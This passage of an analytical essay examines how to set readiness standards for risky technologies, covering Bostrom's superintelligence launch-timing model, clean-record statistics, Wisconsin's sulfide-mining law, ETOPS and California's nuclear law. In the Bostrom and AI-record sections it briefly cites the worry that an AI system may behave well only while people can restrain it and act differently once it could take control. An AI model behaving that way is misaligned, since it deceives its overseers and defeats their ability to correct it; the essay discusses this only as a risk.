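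When Bostrom lets people choose the launch date, he gets almost the same threshold as the basic rule. If *n* is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, his threshold is (*m* − *n*)/(*m* + *s*). With 1,400 years of life to gain, *n* is so small that it hardly affects the threshold. But if a technology would raise average remaining life only from 40 years to 41, and *s* is 0.2, the threshold is 0.27% and the best wait from a starting risk of 50% is 26 years. The case for hurrying therefore depends on a very large benefit, which very few technologies have ever offered.

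The table of best waits in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* covers starting risks from 1% to 99% and seven rates of progress. Most of the waits are zero or a single-digit number of years. One of the longer waits appears to be a mistake. For a starting risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, the web version gives 14.3 years, the same figure as for a starting risk of 80%, but the formula in the paper's appendix gives 31.4 years. The error doesn't affect Bostrom's general conclusion.

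### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then changes the assumptions one at a time. The table covers a single case, in which the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

| Assumptions | Best wait |
|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 9.4 years |
| Later years count less, by 3% a year | 11.3 years |
| The same, and life after launch is twice as good | 6.7 years |
| The same, and people are averse to risk | 8.4 years |

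Discounting matters far more to the choice between launching now and never than to the length of the wait, which it changes only from 9.4 to 11.3 years. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the average of 1,400 years of life that a successful launch would bring is worth only about 33 years today, and the average of 40 years that people already have is worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the shorter one, compared with 35 times as much without discounting. The highest acceptable risk for an immediate launch therefore falls from 97% to 44%. People who quote the 97% figure are assuming that a year of life in the distant future matters as much as the coming year.

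Discounting can also make the best wait so long that it is close to a ban. If the risk starts at 80% and falls by only 0.1% a year, the best wait is zero without discounting and 612 years with a 3% discount rate.

People have more reason to hurry if life after the launch is much better. But once the improvement is large enough, making it larger hardly changes the best launch date, because people mainly want to maximise their chance of reaching that better life.

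Risk aversion lengthens the wait. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. When he models this aversion with a value from health economics, the waits grow only modestly. However, the studies behind that value asked people about lives of ordinary length, and their answers may be a poor guide to how they would gamble for a thousand years.

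With all these adjustments, the risk at the best launch date still varies widely with the speed of progress. If the starting risk is 80%, the risk at that date is 0.6% when progress is extremely fast and 71% when it is extremely slow.

### A pause after the technology exists

So far the rate of progress has been constant. Bostrom thinks it will jump once the first launchable system exists, because researchers will be able to study it and use it in their work. He expects the easy gains to run out soon afterwards.

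In one version of Bostrom's phased model, a system is available today. The launch risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the following five years and 2% a year after that. If the risk starts at 50%, it is 35% after 0.3 years, 26% after 1.3 years and 20% after 6.3 years. Bostrom finds it best to launch after 1.3 years.

Under the basic rule, a background risk of 1/40 gives a launch threshold of 8% while the risk is falling by 25% a year, so people should keep waiting. When the fall slows to 5% a year, the threshold rises to 33%. The risk is then 26%, so they should launch immediately. They launch because safety work has slowed, although a 26% chance of catastrophe is no more acceptable in itself than it was before.

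For the phased model, Bostrom reports the best pause for each combination of eight schedules of progress and seven starting risks. The best pause is longer than zero in 44 of these 56 cases, and in 32 of those 44 it ends exactly when a phase does, to the precision printed. The finding that pauses should last months or a few years therefore comes largely from the assumption that rapid progress lasts 1.3 years. If rapid progress lasted ten years, the best pause could be much longer.

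Bostrom also considers what people should do if they can make the technology arrive sooner. Suppose that it would normally take five years, that the risk would start at 50% and fall by 5% a year in the meantime, and that the same burst of progress would follow. The best plan, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is then to develop the system immediately and pause for 1.3 years afterward.

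This advice has two weak points. First, the burst of safety progress is plausible, but nobody has measured it. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably expect less from it, because they think a system may behave well only while people can still restrain it. Second, the plan requires developers to stop just when the temptation to launch is strongest. Bostrom says the leading developer is ahead by a few months at most, which is shorter than many of the pauses he recommends. He also lists ways a badly designed pause could do harm, and says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

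In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper less cautiously, as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, older than most of the people whose interests Bostrom's model adds together, so the model would normally give him a reason to want an earlier launch. But he fears that the race to superintelligence will kill him before he turns 65.

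### What existing people want

Many critics object that the paper leaves out much of what existing people care about. People want their children and grandchildren to live, and they want humanity to continue after they die. If everyone became infertile tomorrow but lived out a happy life, nearly everybody would regard it as a catastrophe, yet a model that counts only years of healthy life would show no loss.

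This is a good objection, and one can accept it without taking the impersonal view. If existing people want humanity to survive, a launch that risks extinction threatens both their lives and something else they value. How much this changes the launch date depends on how much they would sacrifice for humanity's survival. In the earlier example, existing people who would give up a tenth of their chance of seeing a safe launch would wait twice as long and accept about a fifth of the risk.

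Bostrom accepts in an introductory note to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that his analysis leaves out important factors needed to find the best date all things considered. He has also answered critics by pointing out that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on future generations. That is true, but it shows only that people give the future less weight than the present, and even a small weight can make a large difference when extinction is at stake.

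### Longer lives by other means

The second large assumption is that only superintelligence can greatly extend life. If doctors learned to slow ageing without it, the background risk would fall and waiting would be less dangerous. In the basic model with *s* at 0.2, cutting the background risk to a tenth lengthens the best wait from 7.5 years to 18.5.

Bostrom gives the example of people becoming confident that age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. They might then reasonably wait 50 years to launch superintelligence, since most of them would expect to live that long. The credible prospect of a treatment would be enough to change their plans, even if the treatment did not exist yet.

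He answers that large falls in mortality are unlikely to come quickly, because new treatments must go through long clinical trials and then reach billions of people. He considers a breakthrough more plausible if superintelligence is several decades away. He adds that even if people stopped dying altogether, launching superintelligence might eventually be their best choice, provided that life afterwards would be much better, that they discount the future and that safety work keeps making progress.

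In the phased model, if a system is available today at a starting risk of 80%, the best pause is 6.3 years at current death rates. If death rates fall at once to the level Bostrom expects after a successful launch, the pause grows to 18 years, or to 34 years with a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%. But Bostrom never estimates how likely such a fall is, and his main tables hold death rates constant. If medicine has a fair chance of slowing ageing in the next few decades, those tables are biased towards launching early.

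The background risk could also rise. Bostrom worries that AI systems slightly weaker than superintelligence might spread biological weapons or help start a war, which would be a reason for a shorter pause.

### A rate that nobody has measured

The timing rule is most sensitive to how fast the risk of a superintelligence causing a catastrophe is falling, which is also the number people know least about. Nobody has a reliable measure of even the risk itself. Researchers can count papers or record how often current models misbehave, but they can't calculate from either by what percentage the final risk fell last year.

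The errors can be large. Suppose a government believes *s* is 0.2 and schedules a launch in 7.5 years, when it expects the risk to be 11%. If *s* is really 0.05, the risk on that date will be 34%. Choosing a date in advance is therefore a poor plan unless someone checks on progress before the launch.

The rate also depends on what people do during the pause. It is zero if companies send their safety researchers home, and might be very high if they move their best engineers into safety work. In the basic model, doubling *s* from 0.2 to 0.4 shortens the best wait from 7.5 years to 5.3 and raises the chance that a person alive today sees a safe launch from 74% to 82%. People who want the technology soon and people who want it to be safe therefore both have a reason to fund work that raises the rate.

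### The value of keeping the choice open

The basic rule assumes that people learn nothing during the wait that would change their plans. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed what happens when people expect to learn something. Arrow and Fisher considered the development of wild land. A government that preserves a forest can still cut it down if the timber turns out to be worth more, but it can't restore a forest it has cut down if the forest turns out to have been worth more. Preserving the forest therefore has extra value, because it lets the government act on what it learns later. Economists call this option value, and a comparison of average costs and benefits leaves it out.

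An example shows how large option value can be. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a system is unsafe, and that launching an unsafe system kills everyone. Engineers could make it safe in five years if they knew about the problem. A test would take a year and never fail a safe system. The background risk is again 1/40.

| Plan | Chance that a person alive today sees a safe launch |
|---|---|
| Launch now | 80% |
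| Wait a year without testing | 78% |
| Wait a year for a test that always finds the problem | 95% |
| Wait a year for a test that finds it half the time | 87% |

Waiting makes matters slightly worse if we learn nothing in the meantime, but waiting for the test makes them much better. Even a test that caught only one unsafe system in eight would be worth a year's delay.

Waiting is valuable because the harm from an unsafe launch is irreversible. If launching an unsafe system did no permanent harm and only delayed everyone by the five years of repairs, an immediate launch would give a 98% chance, which is better than waiting for a perfect test. When a technology's failures are recoverable, people should often try it and see, as Wildavsky argued.

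Option value doesn't always favour delay. People who die during the wait lose their options permanently, as does a country that suffers a nuclear war the technology could have prevented. Delay also has option value only if it produces information that the people in charge are willing to act on. If they would launch whatever the test found, the year would be wasted. Bostrom adds repeated tests to his model for this reason, and the best plan in that version is a rule for responding to results instead of a fixed launch date.

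### What this means for a fixed standard

Most readiness standards specify a level of safety or a length of time and don't account for the rate of progress. Suppose a law allows a launch only when the risk of catastrophe is below 1%. The table compares this standard with the best possible launch date, again from a starting risk of 50%. In each pair of figures, the first is the chance of reaching a safe launch under the 1% standard, and the second is the highest chance that any launch date could give.

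| Rate of safety progress (*s*) | Wait for 1% | A person alive today | Humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 years | 94%, best 94% | 98.8%, best 99.6% |
| 0.2 | 20 years | 61%, best 74% | 97.1%, best 97.2% |
| 0.02 | 196 years | 0.7%, best 50% | 81%, best 85% |

For humanity as a whole, the 1% standard is close to the best choice across a hundredfold range of rates of progress. For people alive today, it works well if progress is fast, but slow progress makes it disastrous because nearly all of them die before the launch. A fixed safety level is therefore much easier to defend on the impersonal view, or for a technology whose benefits people can live without.

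A fixed waiting period controls the danger less well. After ten years, the risk would be almost zero if *s* were 2, but 7% if *s* were 0.2 and 41% if *s* were 0.02. Unless someone measures progress, a ten-year moratorium could end at any of these levels of risk.

Developers often do much of the safety research themselves. If a standard used the timing rule directly and relaxed whenever progress slowed, they could get permission to launch by doing that research badly or by claiming that it had stalled. Under a fixed safety level, the only honest way for them to launch sooner is to make the technology safer sooner. A legislature could therefore keep the fixed level, require regular public estimates of the rate of progress, and treat a slowdown as a reason to spend more on safety research before it considered accepting more risk.

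## Duration-based tests

Fixed waiting periods ignore the rate of safety progress, but campaigners and legislators keep proposing them because anyone can check whether they have ended. Some proposals require only that a set date pass, which is almost no evidence of safety. Others require a set period in which the technology runs without a specified failure, or in which the society that would use it avoids a specified disaster. A clean record of either kind is weaker evidence of safety than most people would guess.

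### Waiting for a date

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted laboratories and outside experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading laboratory paused.

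The signatories also wrote that developers should build powerful AI only once they were confident that its effects would be positive and its risks manageable. A six-month pause could not have shown this, but it would have been a useful test of whether rival companies could stop together, which nobody knew.

In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed a much longer wait, a global ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He argued that conscious machines might suffer and that developers could copy them in enormous numbers. He wanted researchers to use the ban to work out which kinds of artificial experience, if any, would be acceptable, and he allowed that their results might justify ending it early or extending it. The date is a default in case nobody finds a better criterion, and he did not claim that the science of consciousness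 would reach any particular point in 2050. Three gene- and cell-therapy organisations also chose a round number in 2025, calling for a ten-year moratorium on heritable genome editing.

A date is good evidence of safety only when the danger fades on a known schedule. Radioactive iodine loses half its strength every eight days, so a dairy can turn contaminated milk into cheese, store it for three months and sell it with hardly any radioactive iodine left. Nobody has a schedule like that for progress in AI alignment or the science of consciousness.

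### What a clean record proves

Failure-free years are better evidence, and their strength is easy to calculate. If accidents happen at random, at a constant average rate of *r* a year, the chance of getting through *T* years without one is exp(−*rT*), which is 5% when *rT* is 3. If the true rate were above 3/*T*, the chance of *T* years without an accident would be less than 5%. Statisticians therefore use 3/*T* as a 95% upper bound on the yearly rate. The figure of three bursts per 10,000 houses in the heat-block example came from this formula.

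Ten years without an accident only show that the accident rate is likely below 30% a year, or about one accident every three years. The true rate may be far lower, but ten years is too short to show it. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 a year takes 30,000 accident-free years. No single mine or power station will run that long, but 3,000 of them could accumulate those years in a decade if they are similar enough to share a failure rate.

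Restarting the clock after each accident is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because people can keep waiting until a dangerous technology happens to go a decade without an accident.

| Average rate of accidents | Chance of passing a ten-year test at the first attempt | Average wait for ten clean years in a row |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100 years | 90% | 10.5 years |
| One in 10 years | 37% | 17 years |
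| One in 5 years | 14% | 32 years |
| One in 2 years | 0.7% | 295 years |

A technology that causes an accident every five years on average would pass the test after about 32 years, without becoming any safer. The test keeps out the technologies that fail most often, but it barely distinguishes one that fails once a decade from one that fails once a century.

Restarting the clock after an accident also discards the earlier record. One accident in 20 years gives a 95% upper bound on the accident rate of 24% a year, slightly better than the 30% from ten clean years. But if that accident happened last year, the operator with the 20-year record must wait another nine years, while the operator with ten clean years may go ahead.

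### Software and driverless cars

Engineers ran into these numbers when they put computers in charge of aircraft. Some safety-critical systems have to fail less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that this requirement prompted their earlier work on the subject. Demonstrating such reliability by testing would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one computer and 34 years on 10,000.

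The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no statistical method could get round this. They found that models that extrapolate from the falling rate at which testers find bugs also need an excessive amount of testing. They also examined having several teams write the same program separately, with the aircraft following the majority. If each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and the versions fail independently, any given pair will fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. Testers could then measure the failure rate of each version and multiply to get the rate for the pair.

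The problem is the word "independently". In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers write 27 versions of one program and ran each one a million times. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because different people tend to make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that someone who starts with no opinion about a program, then watches it run for a year without failing, should give only about even odds that it will get through another year. A stronger claim needs other evidence, such as a design simple enough to check.

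Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did the same calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than that, a test fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

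Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a fleet can settle the question for injuries in fewer than four million miles. This is the best way around the problem where it works. However, estimating deaths from injuries requires assuming that a computer causes the two in the same proportion as human drivers do. A computer that avoids every minor collision might still, very occasionally, drive at full speed into something it has failed to recognise.

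Driverless cars have since driven much of the missing distance. Waymo passed 100 million miles without a human driver in 2025. It could do so because regulators let its cars carry passengers, a few cities at a time, long before any fleet had driven 275 million miles. If regulators had required that distance before allowing driverless service, no company could have completed it.

### Wisconsin's "Prove It First" law

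For two decades, Wisconsin law required a record of pollution-free years for sulfide mining, which extracts copper, zinc, gold and other metals from rock rich in sulphur compounds. Air and water turn the crushed rock acidic, and the acid carries dissolved metals into streams and groundwater. In the 1990s Exxon wanted to open such a mine near Crandon, at the headwaters of the Wolf River, and a coalition of Native American tribes, anglers and environmental groups set out to stop it.

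The first bill, the Wisconsin Legislature's *SB516* (1996), would have accepted any sulfide mine with a clean enough record, even in rock that could never turn acidic. The legislature had closed that loophole by the time it passed the Wisconsin Legislature's *1997 Wisconsin Act 171* (1998), with 29 votes to 3 in the Senate and 91 to 6 in the Assembly. The act created section 293.50 of the state's statutes. It barred the Department of Natural Resources (DNR) from issuing a permit until the department had made two findings, using information that the applicant supplied and the department verified:

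- A mine in acid-generating sulfide rock in the United States or Canada had operated for at least ten years "without the pollution of groundwater or surface water" from acid drainage or heavy metals.
- A mine in the same kind of rock had been closed for at least ten years without such pollution.

The law counted degradation as pollution if a court or agency had determined that it led to a violation of environmental law. A settlement counted even if the company admitted nothing. A mine's record therefore depended on how it was policed. Isthmus, a Madison newspaper, quotes the geologist Thomas Evans calling the law silly and asking what would constitute a violation in Colorado. The legislature had partly foreseen this problem. It also required the department to have monitoring data showing that the mine had not caused significant pollution, and it excluded mines on the federal list of the most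 contaminated sites and mines whose owners had disappeared, leaving nobody liable.

The law did not require the example mine to resemble the one the applicant wanted to build. According to the Wisconsin Department of Natural Resources' *1997 Act 171*, department staff had suggested language about "similar geologic characteristics", but legislators rejected it several times. Citizens then petitioned for rules that would require a similar environment and a single mine that met both ten-year tests. The board that oversees the department denied the petition in December 1999 because the statute allowed a company to use two different mines from anywhere in either country.

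Nicolet Minerals, by then the company behind the Crandon project, had offered three examples in January 1999.

| Mine | Type and location | Years of operation | Offered as proof of |
|---|---|---|---|
| McLaughlin | Open-pit gold mine, California | From 1983 | Clean operation |
| Cullaton Lake | Underground gold mine, Nunavut, Canada | 1976–1985 | Clean closure |
| Sacaton | Open-pit copper mine, Arizona | 1972–1984 | Both |

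In May 2002 the department told the company that Sacaton did not yet qualify. The reviewers had too little information about what had happened at the mine after it closed, though they had no reason to think that it had polluted anything.

But George Meyer, who ran the department when the law passed, told Isthmus that the department was about to accept all three mines when Nicolet gave up the project in 2003. That is hard to reconcile with the letter about Sacaton, unless the company had sent more data in the meantime. Sacaton may not have mattered, because McLaughlin and Cullaton Lake together would have covered both tests. In any case, WPR's *Gov. Walker Signs Bill Lifting Mining Moratorium* (2017) reports that regulators never made a final determination that any applicant had met the law.

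This is weak evidence that no sulfide mine is clean, though people often cite it that way. Over twenty years, one company put forward three mines, the department faulted one of them for missing data, and the company withdrew before anyone ruled on the rest.

### The Flambeau dispute

Wisconsin had a sulfide mine that both sides used as their main example. The Flambeau mine near Ladysmith produced copper, silver and gold from 1993 to 1997, and the owners then filled the pit and restored the site as prairie. State senator Tom Tiffany, who led the campaign for repeal, conceded to WPR that the mine had not been open for ten years. It therefore could not serve as an example of a clean decade of operation, but he argued that it could still serve as the example of a clean closure.

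Environmental groups sued the mining company in 2011. According to the Seventh Circuit's appeal ruling, *Wisconsin Resources Protection v. Flambeau Mining Company* (2013), the trial judge found that copper had escaped from the site eleven times without the permit that federal law required. She thought the amounts trivial and the company's environmental efforts exemplary, and she fined it $25 for each discharge, or $275 in all. The appeal court reversed the decision, reasoning that the company had followed a permit the state had assured it was valid, and that penalising it without fair warning would violate due process. The court did not need to decide whether the discharges had done any harm.

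The state also lists a small stream on the site as impaired by copper and zinc, but it gives the source as unknown, according to WPR's *Concerns Over Sulfide Mining Resurface*. The Sierra Club and the Wisconsin Resources Protection Council's *A Briefing Paper on Why Wisconsin’s Mining Moratorium Law Should Be Preserved* blames the mine. The two groups, which opposed repealing the law, add that a 2015 company report documented 33 violations of drinking-water standards in wells at the site. They say the state issued no citations because its rules do not enforce those standards close to a mine.

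Flambeau had a violation on its record from July 2012 until August 2013, when the violation was removed for reasons unrelated to the water. A duration-based test is easy to check only if people already agree on what counts as a failure and somebody is looking for one.

### Repeal

Critics said the law scared investors away. According to WILL (2021), a conservative legal group in Wisconsin, they argued that companies were reluctant to explore for ore when nobody could promise that the department would accept any example. Tiffany recalls in a newspaper column that Meyer asked legislators in 1997 to drop the bill because it would make the department judge mining by decades-old technology. Meyer also thought his staff had learned nothing about Crandon from the three examples. Crandon is wet, and the example mines were in a desert, in permafrost and in the Californian foothills.

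Governor Scott Walker, who had voted for the law as a legislator in 1998, signed its repeal in December 2017. The votes were much closer this time, at 19 to 14 and 53 to 38. Instead of requiring example mines, the department must now find that an applicant's technology is capable of complying with environmental law, according to a press release from the governor published by Urban Milwaukee. Meyer had proposed a stricter standard. He wanted applicants to use pollution controls that had already proved effective and reliable, WPR's *Mining Bill Draws Support, Opposition At Public Hearing* reports.

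The repeal took effect in July 2018. WPR later reported that Flambeau was still the only mine for metals other than iron that the state had approved in more than four decades, so the law was probably not the only thing keeping companies out.

Ten years is a short time for this technology. According to the Wisconsin Legislative Council's *Nonferrous Metallic Mining*, the repeal requires operators to show that they can pay for certain repairs at a waste site for up to 250 years after it closes. The minerals that neutralise acid in buried rock can take a long time to run out, so the hazard can grow as a site ages. The 3/*T* formula is too optimistic about such a hazard because it assumes a constant rate of failure.

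### One clean mine among many

The most serious flaw in the Wisconsin law was statistical. An applicant had to show that only one mine had stayed clean, and could search two countries for it. Even if most mines pollute, a company with enough mines to choose from will probably find one that hasn't.

| Chance that any one mine has a clean record | Chance of at least one among 20 mines | Chance of at least one among 100 mines |
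|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 64% | 99% |
| 20% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

In the bottom row, four in five mines pollute, yet the industry is still almost certain to have an example of a clean mine to show. Such an example would have given the department very little information about a new mine at Crandon. A random sample would have given it much more. If the department had randomly picked 14 mines from all those that met the age requirements, and all had been clean, it could have concluded with 95% confidence that at least 80% of such mines stay clean.

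Failing to find a clean mine would be much stronger evidence than finding one. If 20 mines with good records had all polluted, the true share of clean mines would be below 14%, again with 95% confidence. The Sierra Club's paper quotes the hydrogeologist Robert Moran on a 1997 industry survey that used data from hundreds of mines. He concluded from its details that it had found none that met all of Wisconsin's criteria. If he is right, this is a more serious point against sulfide mining than anything that came out of the Crandon application. But some of those mines may have fallen short for lack of data, as Sacaton did, or because they had not been closed for long enough.

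Minnesota legislators have tried to fix the design. A company there wants to mine copper near the Boundary Waters, a large wilderness of lakes, and MinnPost's *Proposed Prove It First legislation seeks to protect Boundary Waters* (2024) describes a hearing on a bill modelled on Wisconsin's. A later version, the Minnesota Legislature's *HF 954* (2025), is much stricter. A single mine must meet both ten-year tests. That mine must be in the United States, in a place with similar rainfall, temperatures and distance to water, and must have used reclamation methods substantially similar to the applicant's. The evidence must come from public records and peer-reviewed science. The bill was still gathering sponsors in February 2026.

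These changes make an example more relevant and leave companies fewer mines to choose from. They also make it more likely that no mine is eligible, whatever its record. In that case, no applicant could meet the standard, however safe the new mine was. Any qualifying mine would have opened at least 20 years earlier, and the requirement for similar methods would count against an applicant who had invented better ones. The bill also bars the state from starting an environmental review until the example has passed, so regulators would not study the new design before then.

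### Twin-engine aircraft over oceans

Aviation regulators started with a similar rule and later found a way to do without it. From 1953, American rules generally kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of an airport, flying on one engine. Jet engines later proved far more reliable than the piston engines the rule was written for. In 1985 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to approve flights up to 120 minutes from an airport under a scheme known as ETOPS, and in 1988 it extended the limit to 180 minutes.

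An airline typically needed a year's experience with an aircraft before it could fly the 120-minute routes, and another year on those routes before it could fly the 180-minute ones. For the longest routes, the engine type also had to average no more than about one in-flight shutdown per 50,000 hours.

Engineers can measure a rate like that from fleet data. Demonstrating it takes 150,000 engine-hours in which no engine stops, and 100 twin-engine aircraft flying ten hours a day accumulate that many in 75 days. The loss of both engines is much too rare to measure, so engineers calculate its probability. On a ten-hour flight, the chance that one of the two engines stops is about 1 in 2,500. The chance that the other then stops during a three-hour diversion is about 1 in 17,000. If the failures are independent, both engines will stop on about one flight in 40 million.

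Boeing wanted airlines to fly its new 777 across oceans from the first day, which a rule requiring years of prior service would have prevented. The FAA agreed to accept design and test evidence instead. Boeing had to show how it had dealt with the faults that had stopped engines on earlier aircraft. It ran the engine through 3,000 simulated flights on the ground and flew a test aircraft on about 1,000 real flights under airline-like conditions. On 30 May 1995, eight days before the 777's first commercial flight, the FAA approved it to fly up to 180 minutes from an airport. European regulators allowed only 120 minutes at first and asked airlines for a year of service before allowing 180.

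By the formula for clean records, 1,000 flights without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 0.3% per flight. A rate near that limit would be far too high for an airliner, so the flights alone could not have justified the decision. They were persuasive because engineers also had three decades of records from earlier jets, knew why those engines had stopped, and could check whether the new design removed each cause. A regulator can replace years of service experience with tests only if people understand how the technology fails.

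The calculation also assumes that engine failures are independent, an assumption Butler and Finelli would not accept for software. The ETOPS rules are meant to keep failures independent, for instance by discouraging airlines from having one mechanic do the same job on both engines during a single visit. In January 2008, ice in the fuel system of a British Airways 777 restricted the flow to both engines within seconds of each other as the plane approached Heathrow. The plane came down short of the runway, and everyone on board survived. Neither the tests nor more than twelve years of airline service had revealed the fault.

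### Eighty-one years since Nagasaki

A standard can also be based on the record of the people who would use a technology. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, but that record is not enough to show that humanity can be trusted with dangerous inventions. After 81 years without use, the 95% upper bound on the annual chance of use is still 3.7%. At that rate, people would use the weapons about once every 27 years, and the chance of getting through another century without use would be about 2.5%. The true rate may well be a tenth or a hundredth of 3.7%, but we can't tell from the record alone.

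A clean record also doesn't show how close people came to disaster. A duration-based test counts 1962 as a clean year because the Cuban missile crisis did not end in nuclear war. But John F. Kennedy, whom Finke quotes, reportedly put the chance that it would at one in three or higher. If he was right, that one crisis carried at least as much risk as 81 years at 0.5% a year.

A further difficulty arises if the failure would leave nobody to record it. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described it in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), a paper about asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural disasters. People can only look back on a history that left people alive, so the worst disasters will be missing from their past however likely those disasters were. Suppose that a disaster had a probability *P* of happening and that observers would survive it with probability *Q*. Among the histories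 that still contain observers, the share in which it happened is

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

If *P* is 50% and *Q* is 10%, this comes to 9%. Someone who estimated the danger from such histories would think it less than a fifth as likely as it was. The smaller *Q* is, the larger the error, and if nobody could survive the disaster, every observer would see a record with no disasters in it.

Not everyone accepts that survivors should correct for this. The philosopher John Leslie described a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he would still be foolish to think that his survival needed no explanation. By the same reasoning, our own survival is some evidence that the danger was low. The disagreement is over whether people should treat their own existence as evidence, and philosophers have not settled it. Those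 who accept Leslie's reasoning can use the 3/*T* bound as it stands, while those who accept the shadow must treat the record as even weaker evidence of safety.

The anthropic shadow hardly matters for the use of a single nuclear weapon, because billions of people would have survived to remember it. It could matter a lot for an all-out nuclear war, and it would matter most for a technology that might kill everyone.

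The 81 years are also probably not the record of a single society. One country had nuclear weapons in 1945 and nine have them now, with different leaders, missiles and warning systems. The good behaviour of two superpowers in the 1970s is weak evidence of what nine states will do in the 2030s.

### When the technology keeps changing

Every calculation so far assumes that people will keep using the same technology that has the clean record. Boeing's 737 had flown for half a century when the company introduced the 737 MAX, which had larger engines and new software that could push the nose down. Two of the new aircraft crashed within five months, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The older models' long record had helped make people comfortable with the new one.

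AI changes much faster than aircraft. A ten-year clean record ending in October 2026 would have begun before researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Developers replace their leading models within months, so no version builds up a long record.

A popular model runs in millions of copies, so it quickly builds up experience of ordinary mistakes, as a fleet of cars does. But the copies all share the same flaws, and a million of them provide no more evidence than one about how a system would behave once it could take control, which is Yudkowsky and Soares's worry.

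A record can also fail to carry over to new conditions. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996, reused guidance software that had worked well on Ariane 4. The new rocket flew a faster path, a number grew too large for the software to handle, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch. The AI treaty Finke has in mind would create the same problem by limiting the computing power used in training, since companies' clean record would cover only systems trained below the limit. Accidents with those systems would still be a good reason to keep the limit.

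Whoever drafted such a treaty would also have to define "incident". The AI Risk Repository, which Finke cites, counted 370 AI incidents in 2025, or about one a day. A standard of zero incidents would never be met, so the treaty would need a severity threshold. Someone would then have to decide whether to blame each incident on the AI system or on its user, owner or manufacturer, and Finke thinks this question may have no clear answer.

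Malicious actors caused 211 of those 370 incidents, even though there was no treaty for them to influence. If one serious incident restarted a ten-year clock, a group that wanted to keep AI restricted would need to cause only one per decade. Companies that wanted the restrictions lifted would be tempted to hide whatever went wrong. Aviation reduces that temptation through a confidential scheme, run by NASA since 1976, that gives American pilots some protection from penalties when they report their own mistakes. Few pilots would do so if a single report could ground the industry for ten years.

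Investigators could decide case by case whether an incident should restart the clock. They could disregard sabotage and count a near miss that exposed a serious flaw. This would be a better test, but it would depend on their judgement rather than on elapsed time.

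## Tests that list conditions in advance

A listed-condition test may require that certain problems be solved or that the risk stay below a set number. Such a list can be clear and still have little to do with the danger that made people want it. One example is the list California has had for fifty years.

### California's nuclear law

In June 1976, California voters rejected Proposition 15, which would have put strict safety conditions on nuclear power. Days before the vote, the state's legislators had passed a milder package. Under that package, the California Energy Commission may not certify a new nuclear fission plant until it finds that the federal government has approved a demonstrated way to dispose of high-level waste permanently. A companion provision concerns the reprocessing of spent fuel.

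The California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications (2026) notes that neither the commission nor the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission has ever made such a finding. Federal law required the government to start taking spent fuel from power stations by 1998. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the burial site, but the programme ran into lawsuits, licensing delays and rising costs, and the country still has no permanent repository.

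California's condition has been very easy to check. Hardly anyone there claims that the federal government has solved the waste problem, and people who want new reactors in the state ask for exemptions instead. In Wisconsin, by contrast, people argued for years over whether the Flambeau mine was clean.

The condition may not measure what worried people. Pacific Gas & Electric, the utility building the Diablo Canyon plant, challenged California's law, arguing that only the federal government may regulate radiation safety. In 1983 the US Supreme Court upheld the law because states may decide whether a power station makes economic sense, and nobody could estimate the cost of nuclear power without knowing how the waste would be disposed of. The justices accepted that California's purpose was economic, but said that a state ban based on safety would have been invalid.

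Legally, the condition is about money, although many opponents of nuclear power feared accidents. Even a reactor that could not melt down would fail California's test until the federal government approved a disposal method. Every design would then pass, though builders would still need a federal safety licence. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima did not affect whether the condition was met.

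The law is better suited to the problem of waste, which stays hazardous for hundreds of thousands of years. But it has a large gap, because legislators exempted certain plants that produce the same kind of waste as the new reactors it blocks. Diablo Canyon's two reactors, which opened in 1985 and 1986, still generate almost 9% of the electricity produced in the state. In 2022 legislators allowed them to run until 2029 and 2030.

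Neither the company that wants to build a reactor nor the state can satisfy the condition. Finland has built a deep repository for spent fuel, but California law requires the approval to come from the federal government.

### Exempting the small ones

Several recent bills would have exempted newer or smaller reactors. A bill covering reactors of up to 300 megawatts died in February 2026, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. The California Legislature's analysis of another bill describes an exemption for microreactors of up to 20 megawatts. At a hearing covered by Citizen Portal, a reactor company's representative said its reactors could shut themselves down without an operator. The Sierra Club's witness answered that small-reactor projects had repeatedly run over budget.

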